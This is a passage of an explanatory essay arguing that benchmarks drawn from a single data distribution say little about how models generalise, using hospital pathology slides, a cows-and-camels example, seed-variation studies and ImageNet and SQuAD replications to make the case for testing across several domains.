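# Why benchmarks with a single data distribution mislead about generalisation, and the case for benchmarks with several

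## What a benchmark score measures

A machine learning benchmark is a public test for comparing models that do the same job. It consists of examples with known answers, a fixed split of those examples into training and test sets, and a metric, most often accuracy, for scoring a model's answers. There is usually a leaderboard too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, had seen many grand promises about machine vision and translation go unfulfilled and began to judge projects by their scores on data the builders had not seen.

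The best models now read 99.87% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an early and famous benchmark. Researchers regard it as solved, but they may not have solved the reading of handwritten digits in general. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a "learning problem", which is a dataset together with a metric, such as MNIST, from a "task", which is the abstract thing people care about, such as reading handwriting. A benchmark is a learning problem that researchers treat as an indicator of progress on a task, and how good an indicator it is depends heavily on where the data came from.

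### Slides from five hospitals

For example, one of the ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. To check for this, pathologists cut thin sections from a patient's lymph nodes, stain them and look at them under a microscope. A scanner can turn each glass slide into a very large digital image. Koh and colleagues cut 50 such images, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, into about 450,000 square patches, 96 pixels on a side. The input, x, is a patch, and the correct answer, y, is whether the middle of the patch contains any tumour, which they read off from outlines that pathologists had drawn on the slides.

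A model learns its parameters from the training set. Its builders use a second portion of the data, the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes using the test set only after these steps are finished, to measure performance on unseen images.

Any such collection is drawn from a distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which a source produces inputs and their correct answers. For a hospital, these are how often each possible patch appears and how often a patch that looks like that contains tumour. Nobody can write this distribution down, but every slide is a sample from it. We write P for the familiar distribution, the one the training data came from.

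A domain is one identifiable source of data with its own distribution. Each of the five hospitals is a domain. *A Distributional Robustness Margin* shows tissue of the same kind from several centres side by side, and the patches from the university hospital in Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen. The difference comes from how each laboratory prepares, stains and scans its tissue, and carries no information about cancer. When a benchmark pools several hospitals, P is a mixture of their distributions, weighted by how many slides the collectors happened to gather from each.

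### The guarantee

An ordinary benchmark would pool all the patches and set some aside at random for testing. This is an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, because its items come independently from the same distribution as the training data.

Suppose a model has some true accuracy a on P, meaning the probability that it answers correctly when P supplies the next patch. Observing a directly would take an endless supply of labelled patches. What the test gives is the share of correct answers among n items, and each item behaves like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability a. On average, then, the test score equals a, and its typical distance from a is the standard error:

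SE = √( a(1 − a) / n )

In practice, one uses the observed score for a. A score of 80% on 10,000 items then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score and multiplying it by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 79.2% to 80.8%. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that 10,000 items are enough to estimate any accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A stricter calculation that doesn't assume a very large sample gives about 15,000.

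This result is strong, and it requires no assumptions about the model's inner workings, size or training.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the conditions under which a benchmark score guarantees anything beyond the test items. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on it or, strictly, use it to choose between models. There must also be enough test data. Finally, the items must be independent samples from one distribution. This is the i.i.d. assumption, and it is what extends the guarantee beyond the test items.

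Benchmark questions depend on one another more often than people notice. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and results on questions about the same passage tend to be correlated. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Patches from one slide have the same problem, since they share a patient, a stain and a scan. One of Koh and colleagues' validation sets holds 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides that supply the training data, and ordinary training scored 93.2% on it. The formula gives a standard error of 0.14 points, which is reasonable only for further patches from those 30 slides, and hardly anyone needs to know about those. For new slides from the same hospitals, the effective number of items is between 30 and 33,560. In the worst case, where all the patches on a slide are right or wrong together and the slides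 count equally, the standard error is 4.6 points. Even that understates the possible error on new slides, because the model has already trained on patches neighbouring the ones it was tested on.

The other half of the assumption, "identically distributed", determines which data the score describes. A score on patches from three hospitals estimates accuracy on patches from those three hospitals, in the same proportions, and the formula does not account for how patches from a fourth hospital might differ.

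### How P can turn into Q

Call the changed distribution Q. Any difference between the distribution a model trained on and the one it meets is a distribution shift. To sort the possibilities, it helps to split the joint probability of a patch and its answer, which can be done in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often a patch of a given appearance occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that such a patch contains tumour. P(y) is the overall share of patches that contain tumour, and P(x | y) describes what tumour or healthy tissue looks like.

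**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, if the hospital sees older patients, some kinds of tissue become more common, but the probability of each label for a given patch stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the common causes. Including scanners is debatable. Castro and colleagues classify them separately, under "acquisition shift", because a new scanner changes how the same anatomy turns into pixels. A shade of purple that went with densely packed nuclei at one hospital may only indicate a heavy stain at another. In that case P(y | x) has changed too, so the change is not a covariate shift.

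**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. A referral centre for cancer sees far more tumours than a screening clinic, but tumours look the same in both. A hypothetical detector catches 95% of tumour patches and correctly clears 85% of healthy ones. If half the patches contain tumour, its accuracy is 90% and 86% of its alarms are real. If one patch in ten contains tumour, the same detector's accuracy falls to 86% and only 41% of its alarms are real. Koh and colleagues balanced their patches half and half to make plain accuracy a sensible measure, but real slides are typically very unbalanced, so a model moved from this benchmark to a clinic is likely to face label shift.

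**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), so the same patch now has a different correct answer. Pathologists at one hospital might count a tiny cluster of stray cells as tumour, while those at another do not. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the everyday example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. When hospitals label by different rules, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the data.

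In practice, several properties of the data usually change at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model for outlining brain tumours that is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a younger population. Image quality, brain size and appearance, and the mix of tumour types all differ between the two settings.

### Time, proportions and new hospitals

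Those definitions concern which part of the distribution changes. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *distribution shift* separately discuss how the change comes about, distinguishing changes across time, environment and group from the mathematical types.

Drift is distribution shift over time. It can happen when a hospital replaces its scanner or its patients change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a new disease that appears during a pandemic. Drift can alter any part of P(x, y), even if the model is used at only one hospital.

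Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training. Suppose three hospitals supply 80%, 15% and 5% of the patches, and a detector classifies 95%, 90% and 60% of them correctly. Its pooled score is 92.5%. On equal numbers of patches from each hospital, its accuracy would be 81.7%, even though all three hospitals were in the training data. Anyone with the three separate accuracies could have predicted this drop by reweighting them.

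Domain generalisation means performing well on domains absent from training. Koh and colleagues test this by training on slides from three hospitals and keeping another hospital's slides for the final test. Reweighting the figures in the table doesn't help here, because the table has no figure for the new hospital.

### What ordinary training picks up

Most models learn by empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The procedure searches for the model f with the smallest average error on the pooled training data:

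minimise (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, call this the de facto practical solution, given that the true distribution is usually unknown. The average takes no account of which hospital a patch came from, or of why a feature goes along with the answer. Whatever lowers the error is welcome.

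That allows for spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the answer that hold in some domains and weaken or reverse in others. If Utrecht sent mostly tumour and Nijmegen mostly healthy tissue, purple would predict cancer, and ERM would use it. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups would have been easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease.

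*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks that learn general-purpose features from many slides. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. The centre was easier to predict from these features than the type of cancer, and when a classifier built on them got the cancer type wrong, the cause was similar-looking images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports 93–99% accuracy in predicting the centre for nine of the ten models.

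Evidence that a model encodes a feature does not show that the feature affects its decisions. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether centre information does, using six foundation models, four datasets, and training sets in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Centre information affected predictions about whole slides, to a degree that varied with the model and the method for combining patches. ComBat, a statistical correction for differences between centres, did not help consistently. Extra training aimed at stain and scanner differences looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that it made every model tested more robust across centres, with the largest gains on slides from the Camelyon collection, the source of the five-hospital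 data.

With ERM and a conventional image network, Koh and colleagues got 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the unfamiliar hospital. Those figures are several years old. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, find that twelve newer pathology foundation models consistently beat older kinds of network at domain generalisation, though adding parameters beyond a moderate size helps little. But a hospital thinking of buying a detector still usually sees a score from somebody else's slides. The score was measured on P, while its own patients come from Q. What can the hospital conclude about Q from that score, and what else would it need to know?

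## Why one distribution cannot show how a model behaves under change

From that score alone, the hospital can conclude very little about Q. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A score on P constrains a model's behaviour only where P puts weight, meaning on the kinds of input that P supplies often.
2. Many different rules fit P equally well.
3. Some of those rules come apart on Q.
4. Models in use meet Q.

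If all four hold, a score on P does not settle how a model will behave under drift, or under any other distribution shift.

Premise 1 follows from how accuracy is calculated. Accuracy on P is an average over kinds of input, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If 1% of the patches show some rare type of tissue, a detector can fail on every one of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. If P contains none of that tissue, failing on it does not affect the score. Someone who has studied the model's inner workings might still be able to predict how it would handle that tissue, but the prediction would be based on that study rather than on the score.

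### Cows and camels

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs and could learn one of two rules, going by the animal's shape or by the background. The photographs in distribution P come from farms and deserts, where cows nearly always stand on grass and camels on sand. Those in Q1 come from zoos, where the background has nothing to do with the animal. Those in Q2 come from a dry country where most cows stand on bare ground and most camels on irrigated pasture.

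| Rule | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q1 | Accuracy on Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 95% | 50% | 5% |

The background rule beats the shape rule by five points on P. With 10,000 photos, the standard errors are 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the gap is too large to put down to luck, and the background rule does perform better on P. But the shape rule leads by 40 points on Q1 and by 85 on Q2.

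Ordinary training would favour the background rule, as the benchmark does. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, only the background rule is right on 9.5% of photos from P, and only the shape rule is right on 4.5%. A model that can use both features therefore minimises its average error by following the background whenever the two disagree.

Now suppose the background rule scores only 90% on P, the same as the shape rule. More photos from P would bring both measured scores closer to 90% without separating the rules. The rules would give different answers on 18% of the photos, but each would be right on about half of those, so their average scores would still match. An evaluator who recorded each photo's background could easily separate the rules by scoring only the cows on sand and the camels on grass, but those photos form a second distribution, even if they come from the same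 collection.

### How many rules fit

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a general form of this puzzle in the 1950s, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies it to benchmarks. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", a word that covers green things examined before a certain future date and blue things first examined after it. The two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

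In Reynolds's version, a model does well on a legal test. It may have a general ability to reason about law, it may be good at answering questions about a supplied text, or it may have learned patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three explanations can fit every scored item, and more questions written to the same template may not distinguish them. They lead to different predictions about how well the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires looking up current authorities.

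If grue is a problem for benchmarks, it is a problem for all of science. People do manage to learn from experience, but rarely from a list of past observations alone. Goodman's answer was that people trust "green" because it has a history of successful predictions. Others appeal to knowledge of causes, such as what makes an emerald green. Evaluators can draw on the same kinds of support. Reynolds mentions sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying suspected features, using background knowledge, and repeating the test on new sources, all of which go beyond collecting more data from P.

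### Fifty copies of one network

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) provided the early evidence on whether real training leaves rules tied in this way, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

A simple epidemic model, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, illustrates the problem. In the first weeks, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal little beyond this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 5 days gives growth of 10% a day, and so does β = 0.2 with D = 10. But if nothing interrupts the epidemic, infections peak at 6% of the population in the first case and 15% in the second.

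For the main experiments, the researchers repeated an ordinary training run many times and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They then stress-tested the copies on altered or unfamiliar inputs. One set was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, trained on the photo collection ImageNet. The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Sampling error can't account for the 2.4-point spread, because a test of 50,000 images has a standard error of at most 0.22 points.

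Pixelated photos are artificial and 2.4 points is not disastrous, but the journal version by D'Amour and colleagues (2022) also reports underspecification in medical imaging, language processing, genomics and predicting clinical risk from health records. In one medical case, networks graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Copies that were about equally good on the camera types in the training data differed more on a camera type missing from that data.

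Yang and Park (2026) found a much larger gap in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They built a small artificial world of 5,175 cities, which appear in the training data only as strings of characters in statements about them, such as the distance between two cities. They trained 278 models on these statements, again changing only the seed, and the models' losses (average penalties for wrong predictions) were within 5% of one another. They then trained each model further on a new task, working out the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the training examples for this task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

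Accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 7% to 50%. On new examples of the familiar kind, the median model scored 89%, and models that never did well on the mixed sets scored as well as those that did. Selecting models by their original loss did not help either. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as random selection would produce.

Yang and Park also trained two of the poor models to imitate a good model's outputs on ordinary text from the artificial world. The two models' agreement with the good model rose from 81% to 83–84%, but their accuracy on the mixed sets stayed around 7%. So, at least in this toy setting, a closer match on P did not improve accuracy on Q. Training them to copy the good model's internal representation of the cities instead raised accuracy to 27–28%. Copying representations also helped in two small language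 models, with 160 and 410 million parameters.

Other work on language models is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training across seeds, with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how far models with different seeds disagree about the next word, and finds that only the larger models grew more alike again late in training. Scale may therefore remove much of the problem, but this disagreement is averaged over some distribution of text, so premise 1 applies to it too. Two models could agree almost everywhere on that text and still disagree on text it rarely contains.

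The random seed also matters when comparing two models on a leaderboard. Christodoulou and colleagues studied medical imaging papers that claim to outperform a rival, and estimated that in 86% of those on classification, the claim had more than a 5% chance of being false. Their estimate left out variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes it, which raises the margin a new model needs before its win is credible.

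This supports premises 2 and 3 as statements about what can happen. It doesn't show that rules usually diverge by much. The best evidence against that is that scores on P often predict scores on Q across many models.

### Whether deployment meets Q

Premise 4 can be false. A hospital that trains a detector on its own slides and keeps the same scanner, stains and staff may go on seeing P for months, and then the i.i.d. score is the one it wants. But it is hard to know whether the data still come from P. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the correct answers for a deployed model's cases often arrive late or never. People commonly monitor the inputs instead, but detecting a shift in the inputs does not reveal how it affects the model. The same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in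 the software that prepares the data, and these can affect the model differently.

Sometimes the change that affects a model is easy to overlook. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, trained models to write headlines for news stories from 2004. They scored each headline by how many two-word sequences it shared with the real one. A model trained on stories from 1999–2003 scored 0.208, and one trained on a similar number of stories from 1994–1998 scored 0.161. Copying the story's first sentence scores 0.110, so using training data that was five years older cut the model's improvement over that baseline by about half. Part of the reason was that newspapers had increasingly dropped the dots from "U.S."

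P can also differ from what people think the score measures. *Construct validity* is how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that famous benchmarks lack construct validity when researchers treat them as measures of general ability. Their main cases are ImageNet, which one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

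Benchmark builders tend to collect data that is easy to get and then name the dataset after the task. If the cow and camel photos were published as an "animal recognition benchmark", the rule that identifies the animal from its background would have the top score in animal recognition. Raji and colleagues' argument also applies to benchmarks with several distributions, since adding distributions never covers every possible change. Such a benchmark can name the changes it covers and leave open how models behave under others.

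### A sample of one

The argument also has a statistical form, which doesn't depend on knowing what rule a model follows. Write a model's accuracy in a given domain as m + u. Here m is its average accuracy over all domains of the relevant kind, such as all hospitals, and u is how far this domain departs from the average. Let t be the standard deviation of u. A test in one domain then returns

score = m + u + e

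where e is the sampling error from the finite number of items. More items shrink e and leave u exactly as it was. Nor can anyone estimate t from this test, because one domain supplies one value of u, and a single value has no spread.

In the earlier example, a score of 80% on 10,000 items had a standard error of 0.4 points. But if t = 8 points, a new domain may easily lie 16 points from the average. The tested domain is also a random draw, so the difference between it and a new one has a standard deviation of √2 × 8 = 11.3 points, and a difference of 22 points would not be very surprising. Testing on a million items from the same domain would cut the standard error to 0.04 points but would not change the variation between domains.

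Testing in several domains makes t estimable. With scores from ten domains, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

ā ± 2.26 · s · √(1 + 1/10)

where ā is the average of the ten scores and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier 2.26 comes from Student's t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and is larger than the usual 1.96 because s is only an estimate. If s = 8, the interval is ±19 points. A detector that averages 80% over ten hospitals could score anywhere from 61% to 99% at the eleventh.

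This is much wider than the confidence interval for the average, which is the one people usually report. With s held at 8 points, the two compare as follows:

| Domains tested | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be computed | cannot be computed |
| 3 | ±19.9 | ±39.7 |
| 5 | ±9.9 | ±24.3 |
| 10 | ±5.7 | ±19.0 |
| 30 | ±3.0 | ±16.6 |

The last column never falls below about 16, however many domains one tests, because hospitals differ. The calculation also assumes that the domains are roughly a random sample and that their accuracies follow a bell curve. Hospitals that volunteer their slides for research are probably not typical, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the real intervals will not match the calculated ones exactly.

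Spreading the items across more domains makes the estimate of m more precise. If n items come in equal numbers from k domains, the standard error of the estimate is roughly √(t²/k + a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy. This is 8.0 points for 10,000 items from one domain, but 4.7 points for 100 items, ten from each of ten domains.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for rankings of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It treats each benchmark as one draw from a population of possible benchmarks. Adding even infinitely many tasks to the benchmarks already in use does not remove the error that arises because some models suit some benchmarks better than others. For rankings over diverse tasks, the paper projects that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability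 from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 would be a perfectly stable ranking.

A benchmark that is equally hard for every model leaves their ranking unchanged. If a hospital's slides were equally difficult for all detectors, a buyer could still use them to pick the best detector, though not to find out how good it is. In the cow and camel case even the ranking is wrong, because grass and sand favour one rule over the other.

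In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose an experimenter shows forty people twenty nouns and twenty verbs, finds that they recognise the nouns faster, and concludes that this is true of nouns in general. The usual statistics treated the people as a sample from a population, but treated the words as if there were no others. Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that psychologists still do this with stimuli, tasks and research sites, and that it can dramatically inflate the rate of false positives. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain scanning, where few researchers would compare two groups of five highly variable people but many compare equally small sets of pictures. A benchmark with 10,000 items from one source has the same problem, because it samples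 many items but only one source.

### Must a test match the training data?

A test doesn't have to match the training data to be statistically valid. A random sample from Q estimates accuracy on Q with the same guarantee, whatever the model was trained on. Some would object that it is unfair to test a model on things it wasn't taught. A matched test is the right one for checking whether the training procedure worked, but a hospital buying a detector needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own patients.

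The complaint about fairness is partly justified. Under concept shift, if nothing in a patch shows which hospital's labelling rule applies, no detector can be right in both places. A low score on Q is then not evidence that the detector learned badly, although it still means the detector would work poorly for the hospital.

Most of the shifts that worry people are milder than this. Søgaard and colleagues chose shifts that any user would expect a decent model to handle, such as moving from one newspaper's articles to another's, or from one day's tweets to the next. A model can also do badly on test data from the same dataset it was trained on. *Splytters* (2026), which describes a software library for making difficult train-test splits, uses a toy problem in which a classifier must separate two interlocking crescents of points. The same kind of classifier scores 98% when the test points are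 a random fifth of the data, but between 59% and 91% on five splits that make the test points unlike the training points.

### Reweighting the test items

A more technical objection is that P may already contain the information needed, so that an evaluator can correct the score by giving more weight to items that are common in Q. If q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities of an input x under Q and P, then

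accuracy on Q = average over P of [ q(x)/p(x) × (1 if the answer to x is right, 0 if wrong) ]

Test results from one distribution, P, can be reweighted to estimate a model's performance on another, Q. Under covariate shift this is exact, provided that P includes every kind of input that Q does and the evaluator knows the weights.

Reweighting works for the cows and camels. Each whole photo determines which animal it shows, so only the mix of photos changes between P and Q2. Photos with the expected background fall from 95% to 5% and get a weight of 1/19, while those with the unexpected background rise from 5% to 95% and get a weight of 19. The reweighted scores are 5% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule, both correct. Reweighting reduces precision, because about 500 of the 10,000 photos now carry 95% of the weight. The standard error for the shape rule grows from 0.3 to 1.3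 points. If P had contained no cows on sand or camels on grass, reweighting would have been impossible.

Søgaard and colleagues doubt that this works for language. They took seven tasks and compared random splits with two harder ways of dividing the same data. One put the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set. The other was adversarial: it picked a sentence at random and held out its nearest neighbours, to make the test set as distant from the training set as possible. Then they tested on new samples from similar sources. They mostly report the share of a simple baseline's errors that a model removes, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. Three of the tasks give an idea of the results:

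| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. Adversarial splits gave closer estimates on average, but these were still too high for four tasks. The ranking of models could also differ between random splits and new samples. Removing one layer from the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

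They conclude from this that reweighting the old data cannot recover performance on new data. If a deliberately awkward selection of the old items is still easier than the new ones, the new ones must differ in some way that the old items don't capture. The evidence suggests this but does not prove it, because they did not run any reweighting, their adversarial splits only approximate the worst case, and distance between sentences is not the same as difficulty. Still, the tagger's remaining error nearly doubled on the new newspaper sample, even though that sample did not look very different from the old data. A simple classifier could tell it from the benchmark's development set 69% of the time, against 64% for the benchmark's own test set.

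Even when reweighting succeeds, a single distribution is not enough, because the weights contain q(x), which can only be learned by observing Q.

### Bounds on the error

Learning theory offers a guarantee of another kind. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how badly a model trained on one distribution can do on another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, writes out a version of their bound. In the notation used here, it is:

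error on Q ≤ lowest error on P + 2C√(V/n) + average over P of |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| + d(P, Q)

With high probability, the error on Q is no greater than the sum of four terms. The first is the lowest error on P that any rule available to the training procedure could achieve. The second covers the risk of choosing a worse rule from only n training items, where V measures how flexible the set of available rules is and C is a constant. The third measures how far f_P(x) and f_Q(x), the correct answers to x under P and under Q, disagree. The last, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs.

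Data from P is enough to estimate the lowest error, and n is known. Estimating d requires inputs from Q, but not their labels. Estimating the disagreement term requires labels from Q as well. For example, labelled patches from the old hospitals cannot show whether pathologists at the new hospital draw the line around a tumour differently, no matter how many patches there are.

The bound can also be too loose to use. If a classifier can tell two hospitals' slides apart 96% of the time, with half the slides from each, then d is at least 2 × 0.96 − 1 = 0.92. The bound then guarantees only that the detector's error at the new hospital will not exceed some figure above 92%.

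In the cows and camels example, the bound also ranks the two rules in the wrong order, even with every term known. For a rule that is already fixed, the sampling term drops out, and the bound is the rule's error on P plus the disagreement plus d. The correct answers are the same under P and Q2, so the disagreement is zero, and d = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. For the background rule, the bound is 5% + 90% = 95%, which is exactly its error on Q2. For the shape rule, the bound is 10% + 90% = 100%, but its true error is 10%. Because d is the same for both rules, the bound ranks them only by their error on P.

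## Fitting the test items and fitting the test distribution

Researchers test on the same public items for years and keep whatever scores well, which can inflate scores in two ways. In sample overfitting, a model fits the particular items in the test set. In distribution overfitting, it fits the narrow distribution those items come from instead of the task.

Sample overfitting can happen even if nobody trains on the test set. Suppose a team tests a hundred models, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 10,000 items and publishes the best score. Each score has a standard error of 0.4 points, so if the models make their mistakes independently, the best will typically be about 81%. The same model would score about 80% on new items. In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) proves that this similarity gives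 some protection against overfitting.

Testing on new items from the same distribution doesn't reveal overfitting to that distribution. If a robot works only with its camera at one height, and every trial uses that height, running more trials won't expose the weakness.

An experiment to separate the two therefore has two steps: redraw the items from the same distribution, then change the distribution while keeping the task. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give the arithmetic. If S is the old test set, from P, and S′ is a new one, from Q, then

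score on S − score on S′ = (score on S − accuracy on P) + (accuracy on P − accuracy on Q) + (accuracy on Q − score on S′)

The terms on the right are, in order, sample overfitting, the effect of changing the distribution, and chance. With 10,000 new items, chance accounts for at most about one point either way. If the new items come from P, which is hard to ensure, the middle term is zero and any drop of more than about one point is sample overfitting.

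### Guess the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve popular image collections a photo came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. On photos from five collections, cropped to show only cars, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

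They then trained classifiers on each of six photo collections and tested them on all six. They scored how well the classifiers found photos containing a car by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the photos with cars above the rest. The mean score was 53.4% on the collection a classifier had trained on and 27.5% on the others. The Caltech-101 classifier fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the PASCAL VOC classifier fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

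Some of these differences reflect how hard each collection is. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people did better on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%), mostly because Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy.

The results show that these collections aren't interchangeable samples of the visual world, even though most came from the internet. But they don't separate the two kinds of overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that nobody had collected new images from the same sources, so sample overfitting remained possible. Torralba and Efros warned of "creeping overfitting", in which algorithms gradually become too adapted to a dataset. They suggested changing the dataset regularly or withholding the test set, although withholding it helps only against sample overfitting.

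### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht and colleagues tried the redraw on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Researchers had been competing on both for almost ten years. The team went back to the original image sources, followed the original procedures as closely as it could, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

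The drop looks like sample overfitting, except that newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because their builders had the most feedback from the old test set. On ImageNet, AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.11 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. The models' ranking hardly changed, and later work on "accuracy on the line" studied this pattern.

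The team attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder. Crowd workers had picked out the candidate images that showed the named object, and an image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when the new set used only the images with the highest selection frequencies, and an average of 11.8 points lower when the new set was meant to match the original frequencies. Accuracy therefore differed by about 14 points between two sets of correctly labelled images from the same pool.

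In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) use coins to explain a flaw in the matching. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time. Their results match those of the trick coins, but about half their future flips will still be tails. Similarly, only about ten workers had judged each new image, and the pool probably held more doubtful images than ImageNet did, so some images matched only because they happened to get lenient workers.

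When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained. The other 8 points came from a difference between P and Q that the people who built Q had tried to prevent but had not noticed.

The correction also weakens the evidence against sample overfitting. Each point gained on the old images now goes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, so newer models no longer have a clear extra advantage on the new images. Their gains are still about as large there, which makes it unlikely that much of the progress on ImageNet came from fitting its test items. Overfitting could still account for a roughly constant loss in every model's accuracy, but this would average no more than about 3.6 points unless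 the new images were easier in some other way.

### From Wikipedia to product reviews

A cleaner version of the experiment uses SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about a Wikipedia passage by picking out words from it. The F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with a human one, from 0 to 100. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on new questions about 48 new Wikipedia articles. The old and new scores differed by only 1.5 points on average.

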